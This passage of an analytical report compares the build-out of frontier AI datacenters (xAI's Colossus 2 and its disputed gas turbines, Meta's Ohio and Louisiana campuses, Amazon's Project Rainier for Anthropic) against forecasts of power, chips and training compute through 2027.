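- Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power running by 19 October 2025, about seven and a half months after the purchase.
- Abilene had 206 MW running by 24 December 2025, about 18 months after June 2024.

xAI was still more than twice as fast, but much of its lead over Abilene probably came from starting with a finished building. From there it took 226 days. That is longer than the 150 days Epoch AI usually allows, but not slow, since xAI also had to set up a power plant in that time.

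SemiAnalysis's estimate of the first phase, based on the chiller count, was very accurate. SpaceX's prospectus later gave approximately 210 MW and 110,000 chips.

Growth after that was slower than Musk claimed. When he announced a gigawatt in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only 239 MW was in use. Its estimate rose to 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June, and was unchanged in the August update. The 946 MW figure comes from the prospectus, which described at least 220,000 more chips as the next phase of expansion. It is less certain than the earlier figures because it assumes that xAI had completed that phase by mid-June. Epoch AI's own estimates from the cooling equipment and the turbines were 5–10% lower.

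Musk has said that two more buildings would be running soon, Gun Range by the end of November and Spam in December, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). Spam is named after the meat factory it will replace. After the January claim, Musk's dates need confirmation from images or filings. Epoch AI forecasts 1,531 MW of IT power in February 2027.

### Turbines without air permits

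Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mentioned the opposition in Tennessee but not its main cause, air pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines needed no air permit. It considered them mobile and temporary because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. SemiAnalysis presented this exemption as an advantage of the site.

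The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the complaint covers at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW, which xAI installed between August and December 2025. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* says the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and its figures are for potential emissions, which can exceed actual ones. Even so, 1,700 tons is nearly seven times the threshold that the Project Jupiter applicant tried to stay under.

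As xAI added turbines, the alleged emissions grew to over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Neighbours also complain of noise. Gaffney describes a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle.

The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. These penalties might not deter a company in xAI's position. The turbines in the complaint average about 18 MW each, enough for 13 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $10–12 million per megawatt a year, 13 MW would bring in about $360,000–430,000 a day. If the court counted one violation per turbine, the maximum penalty would equal about a third of that revenue.

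In March 2026 the Mississippi regulator approved a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 GW. These are separate from the turbines on trailers, and xAI had installed none of the 41 by mid-May. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the NAACP, appealed the permit in April. xAI expects to finish the permanent plant in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

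On 6 May the NAACP asked the court to shut down the temporary turbines until xAI had permits for them (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026)). xAI replied that its datacenters "cannot currently function" without them. In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security.

At the end of July, SpaceXAI agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It said the work would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). It had switched off 11 by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

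The latest rulings have gone against xAI. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit by itself (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department has filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October Brown refused to dismiss the suit, holding that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's view does not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

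The removal agreement could limit Colossus 2 even if xAI wins. The 41 permitted turbines can support about 860 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1 GW at 1.2, which is roughly what the site already has. To reach 1.5 GW, xAI will need more permanent generation or a large grid connection. It has ordered five large turbines with a total capacity of 1.9 GW from the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

### Meta's tents in Ohio

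Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a collection of sites that Meta built or leased at different times. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, described the newest buildings there as tents, with light structures, prefabricated power and cooling modules, and no diesel generators. Meta had introduced a new datacenter design only a year earlier, but changed course again to match xAI's speed.

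Without generators, a tent loses power whenever its supply fails. Patel and colleagues thought Meta might also have to stop running workloads there on the hottest summer days. Such interruptions matter less for a training run, which can restart, than for a service with users waiting.

Meta also saved time by leasing. In the second half of 2024 it leased more capacity in advance than any other hyperscaler, mostly in Ohio. Patel and colleagues believed that one very fast network would connect the leased and owned sites into a single training cluster.

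A year later, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) described that network in more detail. The network connects 27 datacenters on six campuses, five of them within 6 km of one another and the sixth 75–80 km away. A signal takes 1–10 microseconds within one region of the network, but the speed of light in fibre means it takes at least 500 over 100 km. Pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, needs chips that work in step, so Meta keeps it within one region. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks, can spread across distant sites. A single tightly synchronised training run therefore can't use a full gigawatt at Prometheus.

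The local grid could not supply all of this, so the pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North. The equipment list for the first has four kinds of machine:

- nine PGM 130 gas turbines
- three Titan 250 gas turbines
- three Siemens SGT-400 gas turbines
- 15 Caterpillar reciprocating engines

Such a mix makes maintenance and spare parts more complicated. Pandey and colleagues concluded that the builders took whatever they could get on time.

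Even so, the tents were ready before they had power. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records that five tents in the north of the site had roofs by January 2026. At the end of August, 12 tents there looked complete but had no power. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed warm roof vents on four of the six southern tents, while about 69% of the capacity at Socrates South was running. Four of six is 67%, so the two observations support each other.

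Epoch AI estimated Prometheus's IT power at 471 MW in its October 2026 update. The tents held about 103 MW, and conventional buildings, some of them leased, held the rest. Epoch AI expected 676 MW by the end of November, once both gas plants were running, and 1,022 MW in mid-2028.

SemiAnalysis's figures are much larger than Epoch AI's. Kan and colleagues say the plan for Prometheus grew from about 1 GW to over 3 GW within two years. The two organisations are evidently counting different facilities. Epoch AI's entry covers buildings along one business park in New Albany, while SemiAnalysis includes a campus more than 70 km away and may include expansions that Epoch AI has not listed. Both organisations agree that only part of Prometheus was running in mid-2026.

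### Hyperion and its gas plants

Hyperion, Meta's campus at Holly Ridge, Louisiana, is a larger and more conventional project. Meta broke ground at the end of 2024. In July 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Hyperion would be the world's largest single campus by the end of 2027, with over 1.5 GW of IT power in its first phase.

The utility Entergy will supply electricity from its grid, and needs three new gas plants to do so. The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved the plants in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, Entergy expects to open two plants beside the campus, totaling 1,508 MW, by the end of 2028, and the third in 2029.

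Construction has gone well. In July 2026, Kan and colleagues counted 1.5 GW under construction, in three 400 MW buildings and three 100 MW buildings. A satellite image from 19 September showed three finished buildings with their cooling almost installed. But Epoch AI's entry of 27 November still listed the campus at 0 MW. It projects 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year later.

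On that schedule, Hyperion will miss SemiAnalysis's forecast by more than a year. But Epoch AI's dates may be too cautious, because it ties the opening of all the buildings to the new gas plants. If Entergy can spare power from its existing plants, Meta could start using the finished buildings sooner. Reaching 1.5 GW by the end of 2027 would still require Entergy to supply most of the campus without the gas plants it is building for the project.

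Relying on the grid also leaves other customers with part of the risk. According to Harress, Entergy conceded at a hearing on 7 October 2026 that they could pay part of the roughly $20 billion cost of the power infrastructure. This could happen even if Meta stays for its full 20-year agreement, because some of the plants would not be paid off by then. Entergy still expects the project to save its other customers $4 billion over two decades, but admitted it could not guarantee this.

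### The first gigawatt campus

In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published in November 2025, the institute forecast when the leading campuses would pass a gigawatt of facility power. Four of those forecasts can be set against later evidence:

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | passed by March 2026 |
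| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | passed between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | projected for 2027 |
| OpenAI, Abilene | July 2026 | passed around November 2026, if the last two buildings opened as projected |

The dates for Colossus 2 follow from Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site had about 690 MW of facility power in April and 1.3 GW in June. Even at a peak PUE of 1.2, it would have passed a gigawatt by June. By the same calculation, Prometheus would pass a gigawatt between January and July 2027.

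Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, was therefore probably the first to reach a gigawatt of facility power, and xAI followed within a few months. The order is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI has less evidence for Indiana, where its cooling model doesn't work, than for Memphis. Epoch AI also expected Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, to reach about a gigawatt in March 2026, but called that site borderline.

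A gigawatt of IT power is a harder target, and the date in the table doesn't show that Amazon had reached it. Colossus 2 was still 54 MW short in Epoch AI's August update, and Abilene's eight buildings will have only 824 MW when all are running.

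## Amazon's campuses for Anthropic and the forecasts of frontier computing power

The campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which was probably the first to reach a gigawatt, is part of Project Rainier, a group of datacenters that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis wrote about the project on 3 September 2025, when many investors thought AWS was falling behind in AI. Microsoft was adding more cloud revenue each quarter than AWS, and Amazon's shares had done worse that year than those of its main rivals. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* that Anthropic's spending would turn this around.

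SemiAnalysis found three AWS campuses in the final stages of construction, with over 1.3 GW of IT power "for the sole purpose of serving Anthropic's training needs". The largest would hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. The analysts thought the campuses were earning very little, partly because of problems assembling the Trainium2 systems. They expected the campuses to earn more within months and lift AWS's annual growth above 20% by the end of 2025.

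### What Amazon had built, and when

Epoch AI tracks three Amazon campuses that it links to Project Rainier. Its estimates of their IT power, in megawatts, come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland*:

| Campus | September 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 398 | 626 | 910 | 1,037 |
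| Canton, Mississippi | 284 | 284 | 284 | 284 |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | 0 | 0 | 228 | 228 |
| Total | 682 | 910 | 1,422 | 1,549 |

On these figures, the campuses passed 1.3 GW by about May 2026, eight months after SemiAnalysis described them as nearly complete. The dates are rough because Amazon's buildings have no outdoor cooling units to count, and Epoch AI often has to guess when a building opened from the age of its roof. SemiAnalysis may also have meant different campuses from these three. Epoch AI calls Anthropic's use of the Mississippi sites speculative, and Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, also reported a Project Rainier site in Pennsylvania.

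The growth forecast was right. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales rose 24% to $35.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and Digital Commerce 360 reported growth of 39.3% by the third quarter of 2026. These totals don't separate Anthropic's spending, but a rough check supports SemiAnalysis's explanation. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were $1.1 billion above the roughly $34.5 billion needed for 20% growth. The 682 MW already running in September would have earned that much in a quarter at about $7 million per megawatt a year, well below the $10–12 million that SemiAnalysis considers typical.

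SemiAnalysis was less accurate about how Anthropic would use the chips. Albergotti reported on 29 October 2025 that most of them were running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for users. Anthropic trained on some of them in the evenings and paused when daytime demand returned. Albergotti gives no source for this detail, but it fits other reports. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) said the Indiana campus would do both kinds of work, and in April 2026 Anthropic said it was using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Elsewhere in their article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that AWS wanted to win some of Anthropic's user traffic from Google, so "sole purpose" overstated even their own view.

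### A slower chip with a cheaper memory

Trainium2 is much slower than the Nvidia chips in Abilene and Memphis. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues compared it with the GB200:

| | Trainium2 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 667 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 2.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.8 |
| Memory bandwidth of one tightly linked group of chips | 186 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 3.1 |

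Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to reread the model's parameters at each step. As a result, chips serving users often spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. Pretraining processes many tokens at once, so it depends more on the speed of calculation. Reinforcement learning is closer to serving users, because the model has to write out many attempts at a task before learning from them.

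SemiAnalysis argued that this made Trainium2 a good fit for Anthropic, which it considered the most aggressive lab in scaling up reinforcement learning. In its cost model, Nvidia was clearly cheaper for a given amount of training arithmetic, while Trainium2 was highly competitive for a given amount of memory bandwidth. The ratios in the table imply that Trainium2 offers more bandwidth per dollar if it costs less than 36% as much as a GB200 to own and run, and more arithmetic per dollar only if it costs less than 27% as much. Between those two thresholds, the better choice depends on whether the work is limited by bandwidth or arithmetic.

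The analysts also warned that Anthropic was committing tens of billions of dollars to a "largely unproven chip". Anthropic has since bought more, which suggests that Trainium2 works well enough. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because Amazon is one of its largest investors and Anthropic helps design the chips.

### Equal power, unequal computing

Because of this difference between chips, campuses can rank differently by power than by computing speed. Epoch AI measures speed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In late 2026 New Carlisle had 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents. If Abilene's last two buildings opened as projected, it had 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, so New Carlisle had 26% more power but 20% less computing speed.

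New Carlisle and Abilene are much closer in memory bandwidth. An Amazon engineer told Albergotti that Project Rainier's million chips could deliver 1,300 exaflops, or about two-thirds of an H100 per chip. At that rate, New Carlisle's 686,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 come to about 1.04 million Trainium2 chips, close to SemiAnalysis's figure for the largest campus. Their combined bandwidth is 3.0 million terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 million for Abilene's eight buildings, which have 50,000 Nvidia chips each.

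H100-equivalents therefore understate the capacity of Amazon's campuses for reinforcement learning and for serving users. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

### From 824 MW to a training run

Computing speed also gives a rough idea of how large a model a campus could train. The arithmetic below is not Epoch AI's, though it starts from Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene:

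- 1.019 million H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second ≈ 2.02 × 10²¹ operations a second at peak
- 2.02 × 10²¹ × 35% utilisation ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁰ operations a second in practice
- 7.1 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations

Each step contains an assumption that could be wrong:

- **All eight buildings work on one model.** Oracle has confirmed the delivery of only six, which would give 4.6 × 10²⁷.
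- **The run uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout.** With 16-bit arithmetic the total would be half as large.
- **The chips reach 35% of their peak speed.** This is a reasonable figure for pretraining, but reinforcement learning is less efficient. At 20% the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁷.
- **The run lasts 100 days.** The total rises or falls in proportion.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run that used all of Abilene for 100 days would be 12 times as large. Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, runs would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026, close to the size of the Abilene run. Companies have probably already done larger runs than Grok 4's, but they rarely publish the figures.

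### One model, several campuses

A company can also train a model on chips at several campuses. As SemiAnalysis explained for Meta's network in Ohio, distance matters much less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. A distant campus can run its own copy of the model on a batch of tasks and send back the attempts, and it needs a new copy only occasionally. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a one-terabit-per-second link can carry in eight seconds.

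As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, the size of a company's largest campus becomes a weaker guide to the models the company can train. Project Rainier, which is spread over three states, could be used for training across several campuses, though nobody outside Anthropic has shown that a single training run used all of it. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that clusters of several campuses were still uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only below the largest scale. Campus size can also lead to overestimates, because a company may divide one campus among many jobs, as Anthropic did with its evening training.

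A company's largest site can have far less computing power than the company has in total. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while New Carlisle had 471,000.

### Anthropic's search for more capacity

Anthropic needed many more sites in 2026 because it had underestimated demand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that it had planned for tenfold growth a year and that in the first quarter revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported. Customers ran into usage limits. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists the agreements it had made by then:

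| Partner | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to 5 GW | nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | from 2027 |
| SpaceX | over 300 MW, all of xAI's Colossus 1 | from May 2026 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud capacity | not given |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of datacenters | not given |

The April 2026 Amazon agreement commits Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion over ten years and covers Amazon's chips up to Trainium4. Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time and may add up to $20 billion. Amazon's progress towards the first gigawatt is hard to confirm. At most about 355 MW has opened since the agreement at the three campuses Epoch AI links to Project Rainier, so most of the gigawatt must come from other sites or open in the last weeks of the year.

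SpaceX offered less capacity but could supply it at once. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site at 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents and assumes Anthropic moved in by June. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and will also use part of Colossus 2. That is $15 billion a year, more than the $12.9 billion Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 cost to build. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so forecasters can't treat this capacity as permanent.

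Colossus 1 and the three Amazon campuses together give Anthropic about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, 55% of them at New Carlisle. The true total is higher because this figure leaves out the chips Anthropic rents from Google and its share of Colossus 2.

### The compute forecast published with AI 2027

Forecasters also estimate computing power without looking at individual sites. The best-known example is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Dean started from the supply of chips, and expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as many, which together multiply the world's computing power by about 2.25 a year. The limits on production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the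 supply of the memory itself. *Compute Forecast* cites Epoch AI and the research firm Omdia but not SemiAnalysis, whose reports on the gigawatt campuses mostly came later.

Dean's forecast can now be set against later figures:

| | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World total at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20.2 million sold |
| Growth in new capacity, 2025 to 2026 | 2.3-fold | about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
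| Facility power per H100-equivalent in 2026 | 0.7 kW | about 1.2 kW in Abilene |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ in the largest known run |

The first two rows, based on Epoch AI estimates, show that Dean forecast the supply of chips well, though slightly too cautiously. Dean's power forecast was too low. Even excluding cooling and other losses, Abilene uses 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, and New Carlisle uses more. Dean expected AI datacenters worldwide to need about 60 GW by the end of 2027, but the same number of chips would need considerably more if other sites resemble these two.

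The gap in the last row is wider, although secrecy may account for some of it. Dean assumed that the leading company would use about 40% of its computing for training runs. Project Rainier shows how demand from users can reduce that share. The next model in Dean's forecast, due by March 2027, needs 2 × 10²⁸ 16-bit operations, which would take all of Abilene nearly two years at 35% utilisation. A company could finish on time only by using several campuses.

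The hardest part of the forecast to meet is for December 2027, when Dean expected the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents and use about 10 GW. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents.

### The seven-month doubling

For its June 2026 forecast, Epoch AI analyzed individual sites, as SemiAnalysis does. It found that the computing speed of the world's largest datacenter had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The trend is based on only ten record-holding datacenters. When Epoch AI varied its data at random within the likely errors, estimated growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

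Epoch AI expected the trend to be uneven. It projected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a Google site called Goodnight would reach 2 million H100-equivalents. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028, would then bring the record back towards the trend. Hyperion has since been delayed by about a year, so the return to trend now depends mainly on Cedar Rapids.

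Even if the world's largest site stopped getting larger for a while, the leading companies' growth would not necessarily slow. Anthropic more than doubled its known capacity in 2026, and over half of the increase came from Ridgeland and Colossus 1, neither of which was the world's largest site at the time.

### Chips, power and money

In Epoch AI's data on chip sales, new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold, once AI had taken up the spare capacity in the most advanced factories.

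Money may become a limit sooner. Juniewicz of Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

SemiAnalysis thinks the income will justify the spending. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimated in August that OpenAI or Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which costs about $12 billion to rent. The $100 billion figure is better read as a ceiling. In April 2026 Anthropic had annualised revenue of just over $30 billion and about 1.2 GW of capacity at New Carlisle and Canton alone, so it was earning at most about $25 billion per gigawatt. Some of the difference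 comes from slower chips and from capacity that Anthropic uses for training, which earns nothing directly.

### SemiAnalysis's projections for 2027

The same article makes SemiAnalysis's boldest forecast so far, that SpaceX will have 2 GW at the end of 2026 and about 10 GW a year later. By comparison, all 99 AI datacenters in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power in total.

The forecast for 2026 looks close to correct. Epoch AI's database lists 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, which brings the total with Colossus 1 to about 1.6 GW. The Colossus 2 figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed only 946 MW on 6 November.

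Reaching 10 GW would mean building about five times as much in one year as SpaceX and xAI have built in total. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues base their confidence on the speed of construction so far. One new building, MiniHard, was on course for 450–500 MW about five months after its walls started going up. They have also identified sites and gas generators that SpaceX could use, but they share the details only with paying clients.

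At SemiAnalysis's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, 8 GW would cost $400 billion, more than five times what SpaceX raised by going public. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to lend part of the money and customers to pay very high rents of $30–50 billion per gigawatt a year. It says these rents would repay the investment in less than a year, but by its own figures repayment would take 12 to 20 months, before running costs. It suggests Microsoft as one customer. Microsoft had signed contracts for over 10 GW in 2026, mostly for late 2027 and 2028, and might rent 3 GW from SpaceX until then.

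Power is the weakest part of the case. The analysts cite the Southaven plant's growth from 27 turbines in February to 69 in July as evidence of SpaceX's speed. But a week before the article appeared, SpaceXAI had agreed to remove those temporary turbines.
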